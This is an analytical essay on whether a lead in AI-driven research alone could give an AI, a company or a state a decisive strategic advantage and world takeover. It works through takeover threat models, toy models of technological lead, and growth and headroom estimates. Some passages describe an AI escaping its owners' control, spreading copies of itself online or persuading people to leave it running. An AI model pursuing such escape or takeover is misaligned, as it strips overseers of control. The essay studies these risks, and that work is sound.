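# Could superior technology alone let an AI take over the world?

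## What the question asks

In an AI takeover, an AI system, or a group of people commanding one, gains control of the world's governments, armies and resources, and nobody else can reverse it. Writers on the subject have imagined several ways this could happen. An AI might break into critical computer systems, persuade people to serve it, or grow rich. An AI that did research much faster than people can might also invent weapons, machines and production methods that nobody else has, and whoever controlled them might then overpower everyone else.

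Many researchers expect AI to speed up invention. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Even if they are right, taking over the world would also require control over other people's armies, and inventions don't automatically provide it. The question is whether fast research alone would be enough to win that control.

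### Takeover and decisive strategic advantage

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The usual term for the position from which a takeover becomes possible is "decisive strategic advantage", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) chapter summary for an online reading group, defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The question here is whether technological advantages could be sufficient without the others.

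*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, states the relevant premise as having the means to bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under control. An AI could do enormous harm without meeting that standard. If it wrecked civilisation and destroyed itself in the process, that would be a catastrophe but not a takeover. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, since the dominant party may also have to be safe from future attacks. The entry also treats the advantage as relative to its time. A technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. The question therefore turns on the most advanced party's technological lead over its nearest rival at a given moment, not on how impressive an invention is in itself.

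An actor can have such an advantage without using it. For some years after 1945, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, recounts that several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union could catch up, but Eisenhower balked at the likely death toll: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The United States never launched such a war, and it is debatable whether its advantage was ever decisive. One commenter on Grace's summary pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom suspects that an AI would be less restrained, because many of the factors that hold humans back, such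 as wariness of staking everything on one gamble, would not apply to it.

Pimpale finds Bostrom's definition too broad for judging particular cases and proposes a narrower test. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can, acting alone, stop all others from developing technology stronger than its own while it continues its own development, and if it plausibly has the political will to do so. Pimpale argues that such an actor will eventually dominate its rivals, even if it doesn't govern foreign countries at first.

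Pimpale accepts that including will in the definition has some odd results. A biological weapon that killed 99% of humanity and spared a chosen few would count as a decisive advantage for a terrorist group prepared to use it, but not for a democracy. An enforceable treaty that gathered advanced AI work into one international project could also qualify, without any fighting, and the countries leading the project would hold the advantage jointly. For the question of technology alone, it is cleaner to keep ability and will separate, because no invention makes its holder willing to use it. Pimpale's account of ability is still an improvement on "complete world domination" because it is easier to check. One can at least try to work out whether a given lead would let its holder shut down rival laboratories.

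Willingness to use an advantage also depends on the expected losses. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage, which gives a state a negligible chance of failing against any adversary, from an "overwhelming" one, which also lets it succeed with negligible losses. A government certain of winning a war might still choose not to fight if it expected to lose several cities.

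### Technology research among six "superpowers"

Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter especially to an AI trying to take control of the world, and calls them cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, the next instalment of the same reading group, paraphrases what each would be for:

- Intelligence amplification: raising the AI's own intelligence.
- Strategizing: achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
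- Social manipulation: escaping human control, getting support, and encouraging people to act as the AI wants.
- Hacking: stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again escaping human control.
- Technology research: creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity: making money to spend on the takeover.

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with a superpower in technology research would therefore out-invent all the world's universities, companies and weapons programmes put together. The question is whether such an AI could take over the world if it had none of the other five superpowers.

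The answer depends on how one reads "none of the other five". On the strictest reading, the AI cannot plan or deal with people at all, so it could not even order a part from a supplier, and the answer is trivially no. If the AI also plans and persuades better than anyone alive, the answer may well be yes, but technology would be only part of the reason. The question is open to debate if the other abilities are at an ordinary level, roughly what a competent person or a well-run organisation can manage. Even then, the abilities overlap. An AI with superhuman research skill and average business sense could still become very rich by selling its inventions.

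### Who holds the technology

The technological advantage could belong to an AI pursuing its own goals, the company that built it, or a state. Their starting positions differ so much that a claim about one may not hold for the others.

Much of the literature is about states, usually the United States and China. A state adds any new technology to the armed forces, territory, factories, tax revenue and diplomats it already has. It can also benefit from a weapon without firing it. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which an actor can reveal and then use as a threat, from covert ones, which lose their value once others learn of them. Usually only states can hold public capabilities.

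An AI company has money and computers but no army, while the government it operates under does have one. If the company secretly built a swarm of armed drones, to use Pimpale's example, the swarm would be useful only until the state found out about it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's summary, roughly estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A 1,000-fold increase would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano also thought that a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to succeed in seizing everyone else's. By the same arithmetic, a company spending a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold increase in productivity, but its risk of confiscation would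 be no lower and may well be higher.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are less inclined to rule out companies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they suggest that countries or companies at the technological frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance by securing critical minerals, semiconductor materials or sites for power generation before others recognise their importance. They also say a non-state actor could build an automated military from scratch.

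An AI acting for itself starts with the fewest resources, because it owns nothing and runs on other people's machines. It would have to gain a foothold before it could build anything. Rendall and colleagues think that a superintelligence could do this, for instance by spreading copies of itself through the internet or by persuading people to leave it running. But these methods depend on hacking and persuasion, and an AI that was superhuman only at research might not be good enough at either. The AI's copies would also have to act as a single agent. Grace notes that all the copies of an AI could together outperform the rest of humanity and still have no strategic advantage if different parties controlled different copies.

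Experts who think a takeover is possible also disagree about whether the AI or its owners would carry it out. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect whoever builds superintelligence first to use it to overpower everyone else. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree with them about the pace and extent of AI development, but expect the AI to escape its owners' control. Adherents of the third, the "replacement doctrine", think AI will replace humans in much of their work without producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others.

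### The argument in six premises

For any of these holders, the case that superior technology would be enough rests on six premises:

1. Much powerful technology remains undiscovered.
2. AI would reach it far faster than human researchers would.
3. The holder of that AI would keep its lead.
4. The holder could build the new designs in quantity.
5. The lead would defeat all opposition, nuclear powers included.
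6. The holder would need no other skill beyond an ordinary level.

If all six are true, technology alone gives its holder a decisive strategic advantage. A takeover then happens only if the holder chooses to use that advantage.

People may already have imagined a technology that is still "undiscovered". H. G. Wells, for example, wrote about atomic weapons in a 1914 novel, some thirty years before anyone built one. Pimpale expects the first decisive technology to be one people can already foresee, of the sort that would have arrived in 20 to 50 years without advanced AI, because an early superintelligence would reach the easier inventions first and an actor bent on domination would have reason not to wait for better ones. If Pimpale is right, whether these nearer inventions would be strong enough matters more than the total headroom in technology, which is how much improvement remains possible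 before physical or mathematical limits stop it.

The argument needs all six premises, so someone can find each one likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. That figure is probably too low, because the premises are clearly not independent, and the truth of one can make another easier to satisfy. For example, an AI that developed new weapons quickly enough might have to hold its lead for only a few months, and a large enough lead in quality would reduce the number of machines it had to build.

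How hard the premises are to meet also depends on who holds the technology. A large state has factories and supply chains that help it build in quantity, and its existing officials and officers supply most of the ordinary skills. Both of those premises are much harder for an AI on its own to meet. If any of the six premises were false, the claim about technology alone would fail, but an AI that was also superhuman at persuasion, hacking or strategy might still take over.

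Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a state with a couple of years' lead on superintelligence would have complete dominance, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that nuclear-armed rivals could still destroy an attacker's cities, and that factories and organisations would still have to put brilliant designs into practice. They disagree about what one government could do to another. In arguing for dominance, Aschenbrenner takes for granted that the state can wield its AI, and Fearon writes that he has no considered views on the threat from AIs with agency of their own.

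## How fast technology advances and how much is left to find

The argument's first premise is that much powerful technology remains undiscovered. People discussing fast AI research often confuse this headroom with the rate of progress (how much technology improves per year), the level technology has already reached, and the leader's lead over its nearest rival. A takeover depends on the lead, and fast progress does not guarantee one.

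In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that everything people invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come only about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. But if every country had sped up equally, the American lead in technology would have been no larger than it really was, and the United States would have had less time to use it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. At ten times the pace, the gap would have been about five months.

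### A toy model of the lead

A simple model shows how the four quantities are related. It measures progress in ordinary years, where one ordinary year is the progress human researchers made in a year before AI took over the work. Two parties start at the same level, with T ordinary years of progress left to make. The leader advances by L ordinary years per calendar year and the follower by F.

The lead at first grows by L − F each year. After T/L years the leader runs out of discoveries, and by then the follower has covered F × T/L. The lead is then at its peak:

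peak lead = T − F × T/L = T(1 − F/L)

From that point the leader has nothing left to find while the follower keeps advancing, so the lead shrinks by F each year and reaches zero after T/F years.

| Headroom (T) | Leader's rate (L) | Follower's rate (F) | Peak lead | Time to peak | Lead closes after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 90 | 10 years | 100 years |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 99 | 1 year | 100 years |
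| 100 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 10 years | 20 years |
| 15 | 10 | 1 | 13.5 | 18 months | 15 years |
| 15 | 100 | 1 | 14.85 | 8 weeks | 15 years |

If 100 ordinary years of headroom remain, making the leader another ten times faster brings the peak lead forward by nine years but increases it by only nine ordinary years. If 15 remain, the lead cannot exceed 15 ordinary years, however fast the leader is. The formula depends on the two rates only through their ratio, so an AI that sped up both parties equally would not change the size of the peak lead.

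Low headroom shortens the period in which a lead is useful, but doesn't always eliminate it. Suppose, for illustration, that a lead of ten ordinary years were enough to win a war. With T = 15, L = 10 and F = 1, the leader would reach that lead after about 13 months and keep at least that much until the end of the fifth year. If winning took a lead of 14 years, the same leader would never win, because its lead would never grow that large.

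The toy model assumes that progress continues at full speed until it reaches a limit. Real technologies tend to slow down first. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, accounts for this by reducing the growth rates of hardware and software as each approaches its theoretical limit. If each party's rate in the toy model fell in proportion to the progress it had left to make, the lead in the table's top row would peak after about 26 years, at about 70 ordinary years instead of 90. The lead would also last longer, and after a century it would still be about 37 ordinary years, compared with zero in the simpler model.

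The model leaves out several things that could matter more than the shape of the ceiling. The follower may copy the leader and advance without doing the research itself. A discovery may open up a new field, which raises T. The model also treats technology as a single quantity, but a country can be decades ahead in computing and level with its rivals in shipbuilding. Most importantly, the leader may use its lead before the follower catches up. If the leader shuts down the follower's laboratories, F drops to zero and the lead becomes permanent. A temporary lead can therefore be enough for a takeover if it is large enough at its peak.

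### Technological maturity and the case for large headroom

Bostrom calls the end of this process "technological maturity", a state in which a civilisation has nearly all the capabilities that are physically possible. In the toy model, a party reaches maturity when it has covered all of T. According to the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, Bostrom has also conjectured that people will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, as long as scientific and technological efforts continue. If this is right, every technological lead is temporary unless the leader stops its rivals' research. The conjecture does not specify how far away maturity is.

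One reason to think the limit of technology is far away is that the world economy is nowhere near the limits that physics sets. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments about AI and growth, estimates that the workforce could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 even if every worker used as much energy as the average person does today. It concludes that physical limits are very unlikely to block explosive growth this century. This is good evidence that the world could produce much more, but weaker evidence that much is left to invent, since a country could build a thousand times as many of today's tanks without any new technology.

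*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how much further AI can improve. It measures progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and treats better software as equivalent to more computing power. Current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. Landauer's limit, which sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, would allow roughly 3 × 10¹⁹. That leaves room for more than six orders of magnitude of improvement in energy efficiency, but only about two are within reach of the present kind of chip.

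Their figure for software, about 13 orders of magnitude, is much less certain. A person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime of learning, and Davidson and colleagues projected that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If GPT-6 were only as capable as a person, it would be learning 100,000 times less efficiently, which accounts for five orders of magnitude. They add 4 to 12 more because people spend little of their lives in focused study and because evolution had to build brains under biological constraints. That gives a range of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13. Davidson and colleagues call the work a rough research note, and several of its steps are guesses. But even if the midpoint is five orders of magnitude too high, AI software could become a hundred million times more efficient.

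However, this headroom is in the tool that does the research, which implies that AI could become far better at looking for inventions but leaves open how many there are to find. Even an AI that thinks a trillion times more efficiently than today's could not build an electric motor that turns more than 100% of its electricity into motion. Practical limits may also stop AI itself well short of the physical ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) expects fundamental limits to leave advanced AI considerable room to improve, but *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that power, cooling and data centres may hold it back long before it reaches those limits.

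*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the boldest estimate for technology as a whole. Using assumptions they call conservative, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that ten years of AI research would bring more than 300 years of progress at the old pace. In their equation, new ideas get harder to find as technology advances, but there is no limit to how far it can advance. The estimate therefore assumes that much is left to discover and can't be used as evidence for it.

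Their figure is also an average across fields. They argue that a century's worth of progress could come mostly from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy areas such as computational biology, even if medicine and particle physics did not advance. That may be true, but an average is not much use for judging whether an AI could take over. A hundred years of progress in pure mathematics would not help an AI defeat an army unless some of it led to better weapons, machines or factories.

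### The case for small headroom

Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that an AI can vastly outperform people at a task only if human performance is far below the best possible, and that for some tasks it isn't. Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe. A fork is already about 95% as good as a fork can be, so a designer who works twice as fast adds very little. Other tasks leave little room for improvement because they are too hard. The weather is chaotic, so an AI probably couldn't forecast it much further ahead than people can.

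Grace also lists tasks where headroom looks large, including those where people are slowed down by thinking time and those they do by very inefficient methods, as they did arithmetic before calculators. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, though this "isn't obvious". In the scenario where the objection is right, there is a "brief golden age of science", after which the easy discoveries run out again and progress stays extremely fast only where thinking was the main bottleneck.

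A related disagreement is about what drives growth. On one view, human thinking is by far the main bottleneck, so progress will explode once machines think better than people. On the opposing view, people are one part of a vast set of tools that includes mines, machine tools, scientific instruments and power stations. Each generation of tools makes the next possible, and better minds speed up only part of the process.

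History gives the tools view some support. Human power over nature has grown enormously in the past 20,000 years, even though human brains have not grown. Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can order drinks from across the oceans. The difference comes from accumulated knowledge and equipment, and from better ways of working together. Grace adds that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it.

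Sceptics also point out that computers have far surpassed people at calculation since about 1950, but world economic growth slowed from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. Superhuman machines have therefore helped with research for decades without causing explosive growth. This seems weaker evidence than the history of tools, because calculation is a narrow skill, growth depends on much besides computers, and a calculator can't choose a research problem or work out a proof by itself, the way AI systems now do.

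The tools view makes two claims, one about speed and one about how much tools can still improve. If an AI has to wait for new instruments and factories, L is lower than its thinking speed would suggest, but T is unchanged and the AI can still make the same advances eventually. The second claim is that many tools have little room left to improve. Large electric motors, pumps and hydroelectric plants already run at around 90% efficiency, and no transistor can be smaller than an atom. As more tools reach their limits, all further improvement has to come from the rest, and overall progress slows. Only this second claim counts against the premise that much powerful technology remains undiscovered.

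### Two exact cases from 2026

Researchers rarely know exactly how much further a technology can improve. Algorithms are an exception, because mathematicians can sometimes prove that no better method exists. *GATE* notes that a non-trivial fraction of standard algorithms already match their theoretical lower bound, at least in how their running time grows with the size of the problem. Two results that AI systems found in the autumn of 2026 show how much the remaining room for improvement can vary between problems.

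The Fourier transform splits a signal into its component frequencies. MRI scanners, audio software and mobile phones rely on it. Since 1965 the standard method, the fast Fourier transform, has needed about n log n operations for n samples. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that needs about n(log n)^(1−ε), where ε is 10⁻¹³. For a million samples, ignoring constants, this reduces the number of operations by about three parts in ten trillion. In *Faster Fourier Transform*, Cook (2026) called the result amazing and "of absolutely no practical value, for now", and wondered whether the improvement would grow.

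It grew within seven weeks. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that OpenAI then proved that about n√(log n) operations are both necessary and sufficient for the transform, up to arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. The proof applies to linear circuits, the standard theoretical model, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values.

For n = 2²⁰, or about a million samples, log n is 20 (in base 2) and its square root is about 4.5. Ignoring constants, the bound therefore limits anyone, however intelligent, to improving on the old method by a factor of about 4.5. The limit rises so slowly with n that a tenfold gain would need about 10³⁰ samples. Even the factor of 4.5 may be unachievable in practice. Maier notes that the model leaves out the time spent moving data and accessing memory, which takes up most of the running time of real programs,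 and expects scanners and audio software to keep using the old method.

The other result concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. After failing for decades to improve the exponent, researchers hypothesized that it couldn't be improved, and used that hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the algorithm, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened. The same method lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

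This was a major discovery for theorists. But an exponent of 1.9992 would cut the running time by only about 1% on a million numbers, and n would need more than 370 digits before the running time halved. These figures also ignore the hidden constants, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe as enormous, so the new algorithm is probably slower than the textbook one at any realistic size.

Unlike the Fourier result, this one doesn't show how much room is left for improvement. Any method has to read all n numbers, and nobody has proved that it must do much more than that. For a million numbers, n² steps is a million times as many as n steps. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) reports that others beat the 1.9992 record within days. It also gives a different algorithm, which takes about five pages to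 explain, and extends it to a family of related problems that the original method couldn't handle.

The Fourier proof shows that an important technology can have little room for improvement, no matter how intelligent the inventor is. The 3SUM result shows that experts can be wrong about how much room is left. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. When specialists say that a field is exhausted, that is decent evidence that people will find little more in it, but worse evidence about what an AI would find. Both breakthroughs impressed specialists, but neither gave its owner a practical advantage, at least at first, so a list of solved problems is a poor measure of a technological lead.

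A technology can also keep improving after one of the operations it relies on reaches its limit. Modern AI consists largely of matrix multiplication, and Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* describes two OpenAI results that together put the lowest possible exponent at 9/4. Although that leaves no room to lower the exponent, AI could still become far more efficient by learning the same things with fewer multiplications, the kind of improvement Davidson and colleagues had in mind.

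### Headroom in weapons and industry

Nobody has a comparable proof for weapons or factories, so people can only check which of them are close to a known limit.

Several of the basic ingredients of military power have little room for useful improvement. Radio and laser signals already travel at the speed of light. Chemistry caps the energy in a kilogram of conventional fuel. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and gravity prevents it from making the trip much faster. Nuclear warheads can already destroy any city, so a more powerful one would add little. In industry, motors, generators and transformers have only a few per cent of efficiency left to gain.

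Other technologies look much further from their limits. Landauer's limit allows computing to become six orders of magnitude more energy-efficient. Robots are still clumsy next to animals, and factories still need people. Living things show what is physically possible. A bacterium can copy itself from simple nutrients in about 20 minutes, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. No factory or computer comes close to matching them. Sensors that find hidden military forces, missile defences, and machines that coordinate in large numbers without human help also seem to have plenty of room to improve, though it is hard to say how much.

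A system can keep improving even when some of its components are near their limits. A drone's motors may be almost perfect while its software and sensors could still get much better and the drone itself much cheaper to make. A new weapon requires large improvements in only some of its parts, though the tools view is right that a few stagnant parts can slow down an economy.

Grace also points out that success in a contest depends on doing better than the opponent, so extra performance can stay valuable long after it would have stopped mattering elsewhere. If both sides keep improving, neither gains an advantage. But in a war where only one side can improve, a modest improvement in finding the enemy first might be worth more than a large one in something both sides already do well enough.

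The premise probably requires less undiscovered technology than the talk of technological maturity suggests. If the first decisive technology is only 20 to 50 years away at the past pace of progress, as Pimpale expects, a leader working at ten times that pace would reach it in two to five years. A follower still working at the past pace would then be 18 to 45 years behind. The relevant fields would need to have only 20 to 50 years of progress left at the past pace, and computing, robotics and biotechnology very likely have that much. It is less clear that inventions from those fields would be enough to defeat a nuclear power, or that AI research would run at ten times the past pace.

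## Whether more research effort means much faster technology

AI could plausibly supply far more than ten times the research effort of today's scientists, measured in human researchers or the equivalent AI work. But progress has never sped up in proportion to research effort. Between 1930 and 2020, the world's effective number of researchers grew about 20-fold, while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate. Whether AI would reach new technology far faster than people depends on how much of its extra work would similarly fail to speed up progress.

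### The idea production function

Economists describe the relationship between effort and progress with an equation called an idea production function. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use this version:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, measured by how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment.
- S is research effort.
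- α is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.
- λ reflects duplicated work. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the rate of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse set it at 0.75, so doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 68%.
- β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. They set it at 2.4, which means that once technology has doubled, the same effort produces growth about five times slower.

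Both values come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues fitted β to economic growth between 1930 and 2015. They assumed a value for λ because the two effects are hard to separate in historical data. With these values, the number of researchers has to grow 4% a year to keep technology growing at 1.25% a year, which is one ordinary year of progress in this model.

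Suppose AI raises research effort 100-fold overnight, and effort then stays at that level. Since 100^0.75 is about 32, progress is at first about 32 times as fast, at about 40% a year, but it slows immediately because each advance makes the next one harder. If A starts at 1, the equation implies that A^β rises by about 0.95 every year. After t years, progress is therefore about 32/(1 + 0.95t) times as fast as the old pace, and the total so far equals about ln(1 + 0.95t)/0.03 years of progress at the old pace.

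| Years after the jump | Speed relative to the old pace | Ordinary years of progress so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32 times | 0 |
| 1 | 16 times | 22 |
| 2 | 11 times | 35 |
| 5 | 5.5 times | 58 |
| 10 | 3 times | 78 |

More than a quarter of the decade's progress happens in the first year. Twenty years of progress at the ordinary pace would take about ten months, and fifty would take less than four years, so a single jump in effort would cover Pimpale's whole range sooner than a steady tenfold pace would. But S stands for all the research in the world, so a leader acting alone would need AI worth a hundred times the world's researchers combined, not just a hundred times its own staff.

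The ten-year total doesn't depend much on the exact value of λ. Some of what looks like duplicated work may be a fall in the average ability of researchers as the profession expands. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* quotes an estimate by the economists Ekerdt and Wu that this expansion has lowered average ability by 37% to 53%. Copies of an AI would not get worse as their number grew, so λ could be closer to 1 for them. If λ were 1 and β were 3.1, the value Bloom and colleagues pair with it, progress would start 100 times faster, but the total would rise only from 78 ordinary years to about 95.

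In the equation, the past century's disappointing record is due to ideas getting harder to find. AI Snake Oil's *Could AI slow science?* puts more of the blame on how science works. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed. The essay argues that AI could widen the gap between papers and progress by producing still more papers without removing whatever is holding science back. This is a serious worry about universities and journals, but it applies less to a company or weapons programme that uses its own AI for its own purposes and can ignore how many papers anyone publishes.

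### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much research effort would have to grow to fit a hundred ordinary years of progress into ten. Effort would have to jump about 21-fold at the start to make progress ten times faster, then grow 40% a year to keep that pace as ideas got harder to find. By the end of the decade, it would be roughly 600 times the original level. If effort grew smoothly instead, it would have to double every year, for a total increase of about 1,000-fold.

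They think AI could supply this easily. On the trends of early 2025, AI models were becoming about ten times more efficient each year, and the computing power available to run them was growing about 2.5-fold, so the amount of AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year. Their conservative scenario begins when AI's research effort has caught up with that of all human researchers. It assumes that AI developers can't make training runs any larger and that AI doesn't speed up its own development. Effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which is where their figure of more than 300 years of progress comes from. (Solving their equation directly gives closer to 280, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

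The calculation so far assumes that research consists only of thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse also account for physical inputs such as experiments and equipment, giving them a weight of 0.3 and cognitive work a weight of 0.7. The weights come from the share of American R&D spending that goes on labour. By their formula, if the physical inputs never grew, a century of technological progress in a decade would take about 7,400 times the original cognitive effort. They allow for 10,000 times, which is still a thousandth of the cognitive effort available in their conservative scenario.

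This formula generously assumes that thinking can replace equipment without limit, so that a large enough increase in thought can always make up for a laboratory that never gets another microscope. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more pessimistic equation, in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. The idea is that AIs would first take on the work that many researchers can do side by side, after which most of what remained would be waiting for experiments that have to happen one after another.

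Under that equation, ten million times the research effort makes progress about 13 times faster. But if effort grows fivefold a year, it reaches that level only at the end of the decade. Progress averages about seven times the old rate, so the decade brings about 70 years of progress at that rate. Even this estimate ignores that ideas get harder to find, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear".

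The estimates therefore range from about 300 ordinary years to fewer than 70, depending on the shape of a curve that nobody has observed near these levels. Bloom and colleagues had data on a roughly 20-fold increase in researchers, and the conservative scenario extrapolates from that to a ten-million-fold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse have good reasons to expect AI to work around some physical limits. It could run simulations, reuse old data, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work planning and analysing the most useful experiments. These are reasons to doubt the harshest equation, but they don't show that the generous one is right.

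### The case for broad automation instead

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that people overestimate how much research contributes to growth and underestimate how hard it is to automate. Between 1988 and 2022, US output per hour of work grew about 1.9% a year. Private firms' R&D contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and Erdil and Barnett estimate that public R&D contributed the same amount, which would bring R&D's share of the growth to about 20%. About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment, and the rest came from sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how. They conclude that AI will add more to growth by automating ordinary jobs throughout the economy than by doing research.

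Erdil and Barnett also looked at the 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for medical scientists. They judged that only six need nothing beyond abstract reasoning, and that only one of those six is among the five most important tasks. The eight remaining tasks include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes. An AI that could do the whole job could also do most other jobs, so Erdil and Barnett expect AI to transform the ordinary economy before it takes over research. Like other sceptics, they add that decades of partly automated research have brought no dramatic acceleration.

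Erdil and Barnett's most important argument here concerns the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At 1 or above, enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, the scarce input caps output, however abundant the other is. MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula for cognitive and physical work has an elasticity of exactly 1. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, so they use an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. If AI research were similar, they write, an acceleration driven by software alone would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

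If MacAskill and Moorhouse's model of technology in general uses the same elasticity, with a weight of 0.7 on cognitive work and a fixed supply of experiments and equipment, then even unlimited thinking raises effective research effort only about 17-fold. Progress is about eight times faster at first, and the decade brings about 41 years of progress at the ordinary rate, far short of 300. Still, the first 20 of those years, the near end of Pimpale's range, would take only a little over three calendar years. The supply of equipment would also probably grow, because a government or company that owned such an AI would have strong reasons to build more laboratories.

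The 20% figure is less relevant to a takeover because it measures how much research adds to economic output, and research can produce a new weapon even if it adds little to the economy. Critics of the essay similarly replied that governments competing for power would not aim AI at whatever adds most to GDP. Automating research in a few strategic fields, such as chips, cyber operations and weapons, could strengthen a country more than automating its shops and offices.

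The critics also expect AI research to be among the first jobs that AI takes over, because salaries are high, few regulations stand in the way, and AI companies know the work firsthand. Research also tolerates failure better than surgery does, since one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. Erdil and Barnett concede that an AI able to automate all R&D would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth even if people used it for nothing else. The dispute is therefore mostly about timing and bottlenecks. The critics seem right that AI research could be automated early, but that would not by itself do the physical work that other research needs, such as preparing tissue samples.

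### Whether AI research can feed on itself

The amount of research effort AI can supply depends partly on how much AI systems can improve AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) analyse a feedback loop in which AI systems do all the research on AI software while the stock of computer chips stays the same. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then improve the software further.

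They illustrate the loop with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next two doublings require 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If the three doublings instead require 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over a month, and progress accelerates until something else stops it.

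Eth and Davidson use r for the number of times software doubles in performance each time the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. The research group Epoch estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, the best-studied case, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it about as likely as not that the loop would accelerate.

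By the same measure, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of only about 0.3 for technology as a whole. Software progress may be able to accelerate itself, but research on technology in general would slow down without ever more effort from outside. The case for very fast technological progress therefore has two stages, in which AI improves and then supplies the growing research effort that other technology needs.

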